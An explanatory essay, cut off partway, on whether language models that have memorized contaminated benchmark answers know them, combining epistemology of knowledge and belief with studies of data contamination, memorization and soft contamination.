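# Do memorized and contaminated benchmark answers amount to knowledge?

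## What do contamination, memorization and knowledge mean here?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can answer questions as a result. To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with recorded answers. Many benchmarks are on the open web, where developers also get much of their training text. A model's training text therefore often includes test questions, sometimes with their answers. When the model answers one of these questions correctly, it may be relying entirely on memory.

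Does a model that answers in this way know the answer? Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has tools for this question, because philosophers have spent decades studying people who are right for the wrong reasons. Examiners face a practical version of the same question whenever an exam paper leaks.

### What a score is for

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, tests models on 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems. HumanEval, another, tests them on writing short computer programs. For each question, the makers of a benchmark record an answer as correct. This recorded answer is the gold label, even if it is wrong, and the full list of gold labels is the answer key. The evaluator gives the model the questions, and the score is the share of its outputs that match their gold labels.

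The answers to those 1,319 problems aren't useful in themselves. The score matters as evidence of competence, the ability to answer questions of a kind, including ones never seen. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmarks as measures of generalization that contamination turns into measures of recall. Using the score to predict how a model will do on unseen questions depends on the test questions also being new to the model.

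In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and deliberately put benchmark questions into the training text. They drew the questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 of them out of training, and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times each. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) correctly answered 52 percent of the held-back questions and 95 percent of those inserted 144 times. Only the 52 percent indicates how well the model would do on new questions of the same sort.

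### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers, either exact or reworded. Which of these it contains matters a lot.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes test questions that appear alone in training text from those that appear with their labels, the correct answers. Dodge and colleagues searched a training collection of 156 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) for exact matches with test sets. For QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, they found more than half of the test sentences, as expected since these come from Wikipedia, but without their labels. For XSum, a test of summarizing news articles, they found about 15 percent of the reference summaries, which are the answers. They consider a test set unfit for measuring a model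 once its labels are in the training text. They consider questions without labels a less serious problem, but warn that even these can mislead when the model gets few or no worked examples before the test.

Most searches cannot show whether a test question appeared with its answer or without it. The contamination check in *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching web-sized text collections, splits each question into 50-character stretches and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of them occur in the collection. The check leaves out the answers because an answer may be a single letter or number, and a search for "10" would match many unrelated passages. A "dirty" question may therefore have appeared without its answer.

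Some researchers also count reworded test material as contamination, including synonym swaps and translations, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). In an experiment in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers rewrote every GSM8K test question but kept the numbers and the final answer. A model trained on such a copy has seen the problem and its solution, but the text it memorized will not match the official question word for word. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) extends the concern to fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic training data that point toward the right answer.

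*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. If "leakage" is read broadly, a table of prime numbers in a textbook contaminates every test about primes, and there is no difference between learning the subject and seeing the test. A narrower reading seems better, in which a forum thread that works through a particular benchmark question counts as contamination but the textbook table does not, even if a model could get the answer from either. Some cases will be borderline, such as a benchmark whose makers took its sentences from an encyclopedia.

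### Memorization

A model has memorized particular training text, or question-answer pairs, when it has stored them in a way that lets it reproduce them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a simple test. One GSM8K problem contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it has very likely memorized the problem, because nothing in those two words suggests Louis.

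*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides much stronger evidence from four publicly available base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes a chat assistant. After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the test's next four problems in order, with the reference solution to each. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original. None of this text was in its input. Overall, the model reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval's problems together with their solutions, not counting paraphrases or alternative programs as matches.

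Neither contamination nor memorization implies the other. A model can train on a test question and keep nothing usable. Bordt and colleagues showed a small model its benchmark questions up to 144 times each during one stretch of training, then continued on clean text. After clean text amounting to five times the Chinchilla recommendation of about twenty training tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the contaminated questions than on the held-back ones. They found a similar decline in OLMo-7B, a much larger open model. Four exposures raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and a further 13 percent of the remaining training time removed 87 percent of that gain. Forgetting here means losing the advantage in accuracy, and some trace of the text may still survive. A contaminated training set is therefore only weak evidence about what the finished model has stored, unless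 one also knows how often the text occurred and how much training followed.

Conversely, a model can memorize text that isn't from any benchmark. For example, a model that has memorized an encyclopedia's table of how many primes lie in each range can answer a benchmark question about primes from memory, even if its training data contained no benchmarks.

A model that has memorized an answer may also be able to derive it, just as a person who remembers that 12 times 12 is 144 can usually work it out. Sensitivity to exact wording also does not prove that a model has memorized a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes got the original question right and a rewording wrong, but in many other cases they did the reverse, which memory of the original cannot explain.

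### Knowledge

On the classical account, a person knows that something is so when it is true, they believe it, and they have justification for believing it. This is called the justified true belief (JTB) account. The truth condition is there because nobody can know a falsehood, however confidently they believe it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if the coin does land tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* notes that the first explicit statements of the account came in the twentieth century, from people attacking it, though the account has a reputation for being much older.

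The most famous attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief is Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). It starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that a person who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is also justified in believing the conclusion.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he believes it with good reason. Yet he surely does not know it, because it is true of the coins in his own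 pocket, and he was thinking about Jones's. A case like this, in which a justified belief is true by luck, is called a Gettier case.

Few epistemologists think the three conditions are enough for knowledge, though most still regard each as necessary. They have proposed many revisions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any has succeeded. Two of these proposals are directly relevant to memorized answers.

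A belief is *sensitive* when a person would not hold it by the same method if it were false. Robert Nozick made sensitivity a requirement for knowledge in 1981. Most epistemologists now reject the requirement, chiefly because it implies that you can know you have hands without knowing that you are not a handless victim of a deceiving demon.

A belief is *safe* if the same method could not easily have led the person to a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the main defenders of the view that knowledge requires safe belief. They disagree about details, such as whether a person can still know something if the method would occasionally lead to error in situations less similar to the actual one.

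Smith's belief is neither sensitive nor safe, because if he had had nine coins in his own pocket, he would have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning and been wrong.

Ordinary speech is often less strict. Asked how many pupils in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, a teacher may count the pupils who answer "Vienna". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "lightweight" knowledge. It requires only true belief, and some philosophers accept it as a real sense of the word. Benchmark scoring works much like the teacher's count. In this weak sense, a memorized right answer is knowledge if it expresses a belief. Most philosophers who accept the weak sense think there is also a stronger one, and the dispute over memorized answers is about the stronger sense.

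### Three ways to answer "10"

Suppose Question 17 on a test is "How many primes lie between 100 and 150?" A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The correct answer is 10, and three candidates write that.

- The *solver* counts. Any number below 150 that is not prime has a factor of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, so the solver strikes out the multiples of these. That leaves 101, 103, 107, 109, 113, 127, 131, 137, 139 and 149.
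- The *told student* heard from a reliable teacher that there are ten, and believed it. Philosophers call the word of others testimony, and a great deal of what people know rests on it.
- The *key-learner* got hold of a leaked answer key and memorized the line "Question 17: 10".

All three get the mark. In a second version of the case, the only difference is that whoever typed the key made a mistake, so both the leaked copy and the examiner's copy have 11 for Question 17.

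| Candidate | Source of the answer | Answer if the key has 10 | Answer if the key has 11 | Mark if the key has 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Counting | 10 | 10 | Wrong |
| Told student | A reliable teacher | 10 | 10 | Wrong |
| Key-learner | The leaked key | 10 | 11 | Right |

The key-learner's answers are string-tracking, because they follow whatever answer the text paired with the question, true or false. The solver's answers are truth-tracking, because they would differ if the truth differed. This definition is hard to apply to arithmetic, since the number of primes between 100 and 150 could not have been anything but 10. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for sensitivity, the condition that you would not hold a belief if it were false, which gives no useful test when the belief could not have been false. One can still vary the question, by asking about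 the primes between 100 and 160 (there are 12), or vary the key, as here.

The key-learner is a somewhat more extreme case than most contaminated models. "Question 17: 10" does not mention primes, whereas a model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base has stored the full text of many questions along with their answers. A key-learner who had also memorized the question would at least have a claim about primes to believe. Whether that makes a difference to knowledge is one of the harder questions in the subject.

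### Two questions about one answer

What a candidate knows is different from what an examiner knows about the candidate. A student who was told that there are ten primes between 100 and 150 may well know it, as people know most of what their teachers taught them, and still have no idea how to count primes. An examiner who takes the answer "10" as proof of that skill is wrong about the student, even if the student knows the answer.

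Debates about knowledge in language models have mostly been about the models themselves rather than particular answers. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists whether current language models know things. Of the philosophers, 54 percent said no and 11 percent said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. The gap is probably partly due to the two groups using the word "knowledge" differently. About half of the computer scientists agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, and about half of the philosophers disagreed. The questions were about models in general, so the results don't show whether respondents would count an answer copied from an answer key as knowledge.

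Even if everyone agreed on whether the model knows the answer, an evaluator would still want to know whether it can do problems of this kind. The answer alone doesn't settle this, because the solver, the told student and the key-learner all hand in the same "10". Suppose the key-learner is in fact good at counting primes and used the key out of laziness. An evaluator who credits the key-learner with the skill then has a true belief, and a reasonable one if there was no sign of a leak. But the "10" came from the key and not from the skill that makes the belief true, so the evaluator is in much the same position as Smith with his coins.

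## How does a benchmark answer get into a model, and what does the model store?

Developers usually try to filter test questions out of their training text, but the questions still get in by several routes.

### Routes into the training text

*Infini-gram mini* also retrieved the documents behind the "dirty" questions. It searched for questions from 24 benchmarks in the Pile (a text collection that ends in 2020), DCLM-baseline (which ends in 2022) and web crawls from early 2025. Twelve benchmarks showed more than trivial contamination. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7 percent of the sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, were dirty.

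Some benchmarks are built from material that was already on the web. AIME-2024 has thirty questions from a mathematics competition, and the website Art of Problem Solving publishes the competition's papers. Three of the thirty were dirty in a crawl from January 2025. SWE-bench tasks likewise come from real software projects with public records of their code changes.

Other matches came from people writing about a benchmark. A blog post on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, included one as a sample. A research paper on OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science, worked through one of the test's questions.

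The main source of contaminated GSM8K questions was a dataset built from GSM8K to test whether models can spot mistakes. It pairs genuine test questions with deliberately wrong solution steps and wrong final answers, so a model that memorized it might well do worse on GSM8K.

One MMLU question also appeared on a website of multiple-choice questions in related fields. *Infini-gram mini* counts this as a coincidence between a benchmark and an online source, though near-identical wording suggests that one copied the other or both copied a third source.

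The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort all the dirty questions by what the matching text contained.

| Matching text contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer as the benchmark gives them | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
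| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The OpenbookQA paper gives the answer to one test question in other words. The question asks which of four animals a red-tailed hawk would most likely swoop down on, and the paper contains a sentence in which the hawk swoops down on a gecko. The question "Where do you buy vegetables?" appeared in unrelated text, a string of disconnected lines of dialogue. GPT-4o mini was given only one passage per question, so some questions in the "without the answer" row may have their answers in another copy.

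Exact search of web text misses much contamination. It found no dirty HumanEval questions in the January 2025 crawl, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite nearly the whole benchmark. The model's developers may have trained it on a copied benchmark file, or on a version with small differences that defeat exact matching. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Translated questions can also contaminate a model. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which further training on translated test questions raised a model's scores on the English originals.

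Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can also expose a model to test questions. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares its answer with a recorded one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This steers the model toward the recorded answer, even though it may never process that answer as text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published reinforcement learning data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team, which had reported ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error.

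### How training makes an answer likely

Suppose the training text contains the line "How many primes lie between 100 and 150? 10". At each point in the line, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and computes a penalty, the loss. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, Al-Lawati and colleagues write it as

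L = − Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to T.

The loss adds up how improbable each token of the actual text was under the model's predictions. If the model gives "10" a probability of 5 percent after the question, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 50 percent it adds about 0.7, and at 99 percent about 0.01.

The training program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. This makes "10" a little more probable the next time the question comes up, and each further copy of the line pushes the probability in the same direction.

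The loss depends only on the text, so if the line ended in "11", the same procedure would make "11" more probable. The loss also does not determine how the model comes to produce "10". Training can reduce the loss by tying this particular wording to this token or by making the model better at counting primes, and it takes an experiment to find out which of the two happens.

All the training text also changes the same parameters, so later text on other subjects can undo earlier changes. This is presumably why Bordt and colleagues' small models lost their advantage on contaminated questions after enough training on clean text.

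### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the number of copies of a test set in the training data affects a model. They used MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, and trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of model size and number of copies. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ran from 0 through 1, 3, 10, 32 and 100 up to 3,162. The copies replaced ordinary web text, so the total amount of training text stayed the same for each model size.

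With up to about 10 copies, the models scored about as well as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred copies made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's. A benchmark scattered over the web would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training text.

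Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, found gains after only four exposures. Their models were larger, and their benchmarks were multiple-choice, where a slight shift in probability can be enough to put the right option ahead of a few wrong ones. On MATH, the model has to write out a whole answer.

Even a single copy left a trace in the small models, although their scores did not show it. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the test set,

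L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computation spent on training and R the number of copies. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Without contamination E was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost all the contaminated models, including those with one copy, had a lower loss on the test set than 3.594. On this fit, no amount of clean training would make the test solutions as predictable as one copy did. The claim rests on extending a curve from five small model sizes to infinity, so the precise comparison shouldn't carry much weight. It is more secure that one copy changed the probabilities while the scores stayed put.

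The stored information was closely tied to the wording. The researchers tested the models on reworded problems with the same numbers, and on problems with the original wording but new numbers and answers. In both cases, performance fell to that of clean models at every reported model size and dose.

The length of the solutions also mattered, because each additional token is another chance for an error. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each next token of a memorized solution right, it reproduces 100 tokens without an error about 37 percent of the time, but 400 tokens only about 2 percent of the time. In the experiment, the loss at token t mostly followed the pattern E + A · t^(−α), so the continuation became more predictable the further the model got into the solution.

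Whether the model can finish a long solution depends on the two constants E and α. If E is clearly above zero, the risk of error persists at every token and the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length, which Schaeffer and colleagues call "exponentially fast decoherence". If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance of finishing still falls towards zero, but more slowly ("brittle memorization"). If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the token losses add up to a finite total however long the solution is, so the model has a fixed chance of reciting all of it ("deterministic lock-in").

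Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, can break a recitation. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, down to those of clean models. One wrong token early in a memorized solution can be enough to lose the rest. (Temperature may therefore help in telling recall from reasoning in a finished model.)

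When Schaeffer and colleagues kept training the models on fresh text, the loss on MATH fell for models trained on few copies of it and rose for those trained on many. The extra training began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the smallest model and at a single copy for one with 93 million parameters. They conclude that larger models lose the benefit of contamination more readily. But the larger model may have had more to lose because it had gained more from its one copy. Earlier studies that Schaeffer and colleagues review found that larger models memorize more text, memorize it faster, and forget less of it during training.

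Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a narrower set of examples, had a similar double effect. The researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, which lowered the loss on the test set for models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models with more. On new variants of the problems, however, the loss usually went down even for contaminated models. Fine-tuning taught the models something general about such problems but also overwrote some of the memorized solutions, and in the models with more copies the overwriting had the larger effect on test loss. A model's test score can therefore drop after fine-tuning even though the model has become better at solving new problems.

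Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their largest model is tiny by current standards and that they tried only one benchmark. Their models could solve almost no MATH problems unaided. In a capable model, memory and reasoning would interact in ways this experiment cannot show.

### Answers that nobody could work out

A capable model can solve some MATH problems it has never seen, so a right answer leaves some doubt about whether the model memorized it or worked it out. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removed this doubt by using answers that are impossible to work out.

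The experiment has 2,048 "families", each with a small programming task that has a gap in it, a meaningless key, and four values that could fill the gap. One task might be to pick out all records whose value is at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. A private registry assigns one of the four to the key, say 7. Nothing in the task favors 7, and the prompt states that the answer can't be derived. A program then puts the model's choice into the code. The answer counts as correct if the code gives the same output as the registered version on every hidden test input.

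Singh ran all four values for every family in advance and kept a family only if exactly one value passed on all the hidden inputs and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of them. Half of the families are Python tasks, and the rest are SQL queries in which the four options are meaningless codes that stand for the real values.

Singh then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model. Adapter A trained on the registry entries for half of the families, and adapter B trained on the entries for the other half. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Singh made one pair of adapters for Python and one for SQL on each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Both adapters in a pair also trained on the same unrelated background text.

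Every family therefore has one adapter that trained on its answer and another that did not. The effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

τ = (1/N) Σ (Ȳ_exposed − Ȳ_unexposed), summed over the N families.

Here Ȳ is the share of 16 attempts that were correct, and N is 1,024 for each programming language. If, for one family, adapter A gets 7 of the 16 attempts right and adapter B, which never trained on that answer, gets 4, that family contributes 3/16, or about 19 percentage points. The formula averages these differences over all families.

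Each family is compared with itself, so it does not matter whether some tasks are harder than others. Both sides of the comparison use an adapter, so any general effect of adding one cancels out.

The test also came in two altered versions. The paraphrase rewords the task. The isomorphic version renames the tables and columns in SQL, or the input fields in Python, without changing the program's structure.

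| Model and language | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Gain, original (points) | Gain, paraphrase (points) | Gain, isomorphic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

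The unexposed adapters scored 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options. All twelve gains are positive, with 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero.

The figures are also modest. Assuming the model either remembers an answer or guesses, 35.67 percent correct means it remembers about one answer in seven, and Mistral's score on SQL means about one in twenty-five. Each answer had gone through training 64 times. But Singh ran the adapters well below full strength (0.28 to 0.44, where 1 is normal) and with some randomness in sampling, so the figures aren't a good guide to how much the models could have stored.

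Gains persisted under rewording here but disappeared in the MATH experiment, probably because Singh's altered versions keep the key and its registered value. One of the two training formats was just the key with its four options, without any task. A model that had linked the key to the value could still use the link when the text around it changed. Likewise, the key-learner from the exam example would still answer a reworded Question 17 correctly, provided it was still number 17. The MATH experiment had no such label, and small models had to recall a long memorized solution from the wording alone.

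A model can therefore store more than a surface string, since it may give the answer in a setting it never trained on. It can also store much less than a method. There was no method to learn here, and an adapter trained on 512 registry entries did no better than chance on the other 512. Two of the four gains shrank by around half or more in the isomorphic version, so part of what those models stored depended on the names in the original task.

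Singh says that the size of the gains does not carry over to ordinary contamination. The experiment added the answers in a short, concentrated round of fine-tuning, whereas on the web they would be scattered through trillions of tokens. The models only had to choose among four options and never wrote a program. There was one adapter for each combination of half, model and language, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation that retraining might produce. Each adapter was trained on all the answers in its half, and these may have interfered with one another, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of leaking a single answer.

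### Soft contamination

Real benchmark questions can usually be solved by a method, and a model's training data can include that method without including the question. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if the two share an underlying logic, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. Training on such examples is *soft contamination*.

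One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. The problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this in a different way, so a filter that looks for matching text would not connect the two. Flattening a list is also a standard exercise, and thousands of programmers must have written it up without having heard of MBPP.

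The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and used these to find the training items closest to each test question. A language model then judged which of these items were semantic duplicates, and a stronger model checked the positives. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the problems taken from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The best of the standard filters would have removed only 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and even fewer of the MBPP duplicates.

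The 100 percent figure may be too high. When the researchers checked the first judge against their own labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, a search through 100 candidates will nearly always produce at least one false duplicate, so the figure depends heavily on the second check. But 60 to 85 percent of the closest matches were duplicates, and the first judge also missed many real ones. For problems as basic as MBPP's, the conclusion is probably right.

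Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and exact copies and semantic duplicates worked about equally well. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the copied questions and 2 on the others, while semantic duplicates added 9 points on the duplicated questions and 7 on the others. The exact copies of MBPP questions mostly taught the model those particular questions, whereas the semantic duplicates taught it something it could use on other questions too.

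Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points in three models, even when they made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, a rate the researchers consider natural. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar only in topic did not help.

The model can't have improved on questions that have no copy in the training data by remembering their answers. But the gains mostly did not extend to other benchmarks in the same field, so the researchers call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that the model has learned how to do this kind of test. They acknowledge that their evidence for the shallowness is weaker than their evidence for the gains. The comparison benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28 percent, when guessing would be expected to score 24 percent, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The comparison for ZebraLogic was also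 weak because it set logic puzzles against science questions.

The definition of a semantic duplicate also covers much of what people would ordinarily call studying. Suppose a fourth exam candidate has never seen Question 17 but has practiced on "How many primes lie between 200 and 250?" (there are seven). Anyone who learns to solve that can also solve Question 17, so the practice question is a duplicate by this definition. On the narrower reading, it would count as contamination only if it derived from the benchmark, but its origin makes no difference to what the candidate has learned. To find out how far the skill extends, one would have to ask the candidate about larger numbers, or for the sum of the primes in a range.

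## Does repeating a memorized answer express a belief?

On the justified true belief account, a candidate who writes the right answer without believing it does not know it. Examiners rarely worry about this, because people usually believe the answers they give. When the answer is memorized, it is less clear what the candidate believes.

### What the candidate might believe

When someone who memorized the answer key writes "10" for Question 17, they might believe that there are ten primes between 100 and 150, or only that the key lists 10 for that question. Or they might believe nothing relevant and write "10" by rote, as people recite prayers in languages they don't speak.

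Before the exam, the key-learner has no belief about primes, only the line "Question 17: 10". On reading the question, they can infer that there are ten primes in that range, because the key has 10 and keys are usually right. Some key-learners will draw this conclusion and others won't, since they get the same mark either way. Anyone who does draw it should give it up on hearing that the key has a misprint.

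A contaminated model has often stored the question as well as the answer, but it may not have stored any sign that the text comes from an answer key. So a model seems less likely than a person to have a belief about the key. The remaining possibilities are that it has a belief about primes or no belief.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the answer may be a single letter, which makes a claim only through the option it labels. Suppose a model has memorized "C" as the answer to a question and still outputs "C" after the examiner moves the correct option to B. That output can't express a belief in the statement that C used to label.

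A few probes help separate the cases. The table assumes a candidate who cannot count primes, because someone who can will pass the first three probes regardless of what they have memorized.

| Probe | Believes there are ten primes | Believes only that the key has 10 | Has only a stored string |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question in other words | 10 | 10, if they recognize the question | Unreliable |
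| The question in French | 10, if they read French | 10, if they recognize the question | Unreliable |
| "Are there fewer than eight primes between 100 and 150?" | No | No opinion, unless they trust the key | Unreliable |
| News of a misprint at Question 17 | Still 10, if the belief has another source | Withdraws 10 | Probably still 10 |

Some evidence on these probes already exists. When the wording changed, the small models that had memorized MATH failed, but Singh's models still gave some of their registered values. Fine-tuning on translated test questions has raised scores on the English originals, so at least some of what a model stores in one language can carry over to another.

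### Three accounts of belief

Which of these results matter depends on what a belief is. On a *dispositional* account, believing something means tending to speak, act and reason as if it were true, however the brain or program produces that behavior. Someone who believes that there are ten primes between 100 and 150 will say so however you word the question, and will suspect a mistake in a list of eleven. A dispositionalist would credit a model with the belief only if it passed most of the probes. A model that answers "10" only after one exact string of words has just one of the relevant dispositions, which is hardly enough.

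*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses an objection to beliefs of this kind in language models, based on premises from the philosopher Helton. A system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence, and a model seems unable to change anything after training. One reply is that models do update within a conversation, even though the change doesn't carry over to the next one. Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a model, the parameters would hold the dispositional beliefs, and the temporary activity triggered by a prompt would be the occurrent ones. A model could then have occurrent beliefs even if Helton's premises rule out dispositional ones.

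The objection applies fully to memorized answers, because they are stored in the parameters. But it would also rule out genuine beliefs. Suppose a man with a memory disorder thinks there are eleven primes in the range. Every day a friend shows him the list of ten and he accepts the correction, but by the next morning he has forgotten it. He surely believes each morning that there are eleven, even though no correction lasts.

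On a *representational* account, a belief is an internal state that represents that something is the case and that the system uses as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that such a state in a language model would have to meet. Because keeping track of truth helps with many tasks, the paper treats it as a real possibility that models represent whether sentences are true, as they appear to represent colors and directions. It also allows that no model has a state that meets the conditions, in which case talking about a model's beliefs would probably not be very useful.

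On this account, a model can recite an answer without believing it. If a model trained on a misprinted answer key has an internal state that marks statements as true or false, that state might mark "there are eleven primes" as false even though the model outputs "11". A representationalist would look for such a state and check whether it agrees with the memorized answer, because the output alone would not show this.

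One could try to avoid the search by measuring confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, treat belief as a degree of probability. On this approach evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if and only if

P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ),

where θ stands for background knowledge. In words, good evidence should make a believer more confident. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from three benchmarks, with and without supporting evidence, and measured confidence in several ways, including by having the models state it. Good evidence did raise stated confidence. But when they gave GPT-3.5 misleading evidence on GSM8K, its average stated confidence also rose, from 74 to 93 percent, while its accuracy fell from about 8 to 2 percent.

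They also tried "coincidental" evidence, which gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. On SciQ, a benchmark of science questions, GPT-4o used these answers, and its accuracy rose from 73 to 88 percent, but its stated confidence fell from 92.5 to 90 percent.

Probability is an especially poor measure of belief for memorized answers, which Kim and colleagues were not studying. Enough copies of "How many primes lie between 100 and 150? 11" in the training data would push the probability of "11" close to 100 percent. That probability measures how likely the text is to continue with "11", whereas a degree of belief would measure how likely it is that there are eleven primes.

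*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines *interpretationism* as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions just when crediting it with them, and with being rational, explains its behavior well. A good explanation, roughly, is much simpler than its rivals and still predicts what the system would do in many other circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. "She wanted coffee and believed the shop sold it" explains a coffee purchase far more simply than cell biology would, and it predicts nearly as well.

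If a model answers Question 17 only in its original wording, the explanation that it has stored the text is as simple as the explanation that it believes there are ten primes and wants to answer truthfully. The stored-text explanation also predicts better, because it covers what the model does when the answer key wrongly lists 11. If the model passes the other probes too, the belief explanation becomes more plausible, because the stored-text explanation then needs a separate stored text for each probe.

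*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more skeptical, arguing that a simple question-answering program built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, although the idea of having beliefs at least makes sense for some larger systems that contain one. On that view, passing all the probes would show only that the simple program is very good at producing likely continuations.

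### Is the output about anything?

A belief that there are ten primes is about primes. If a model's outputs aren't about anything, they can't express that belief, no matter how many probes the model passes.

The best-known argument for this conclusion comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate *form*, the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, from *meaning*, which they define as a relation

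M ⊆ E × I

between expressions (E) and the communicative intents (I) that people use them to evoke. M is a set of pairs (e, i), and to understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns an actual window. A system that trains only on text sees the expressions and never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation between them.

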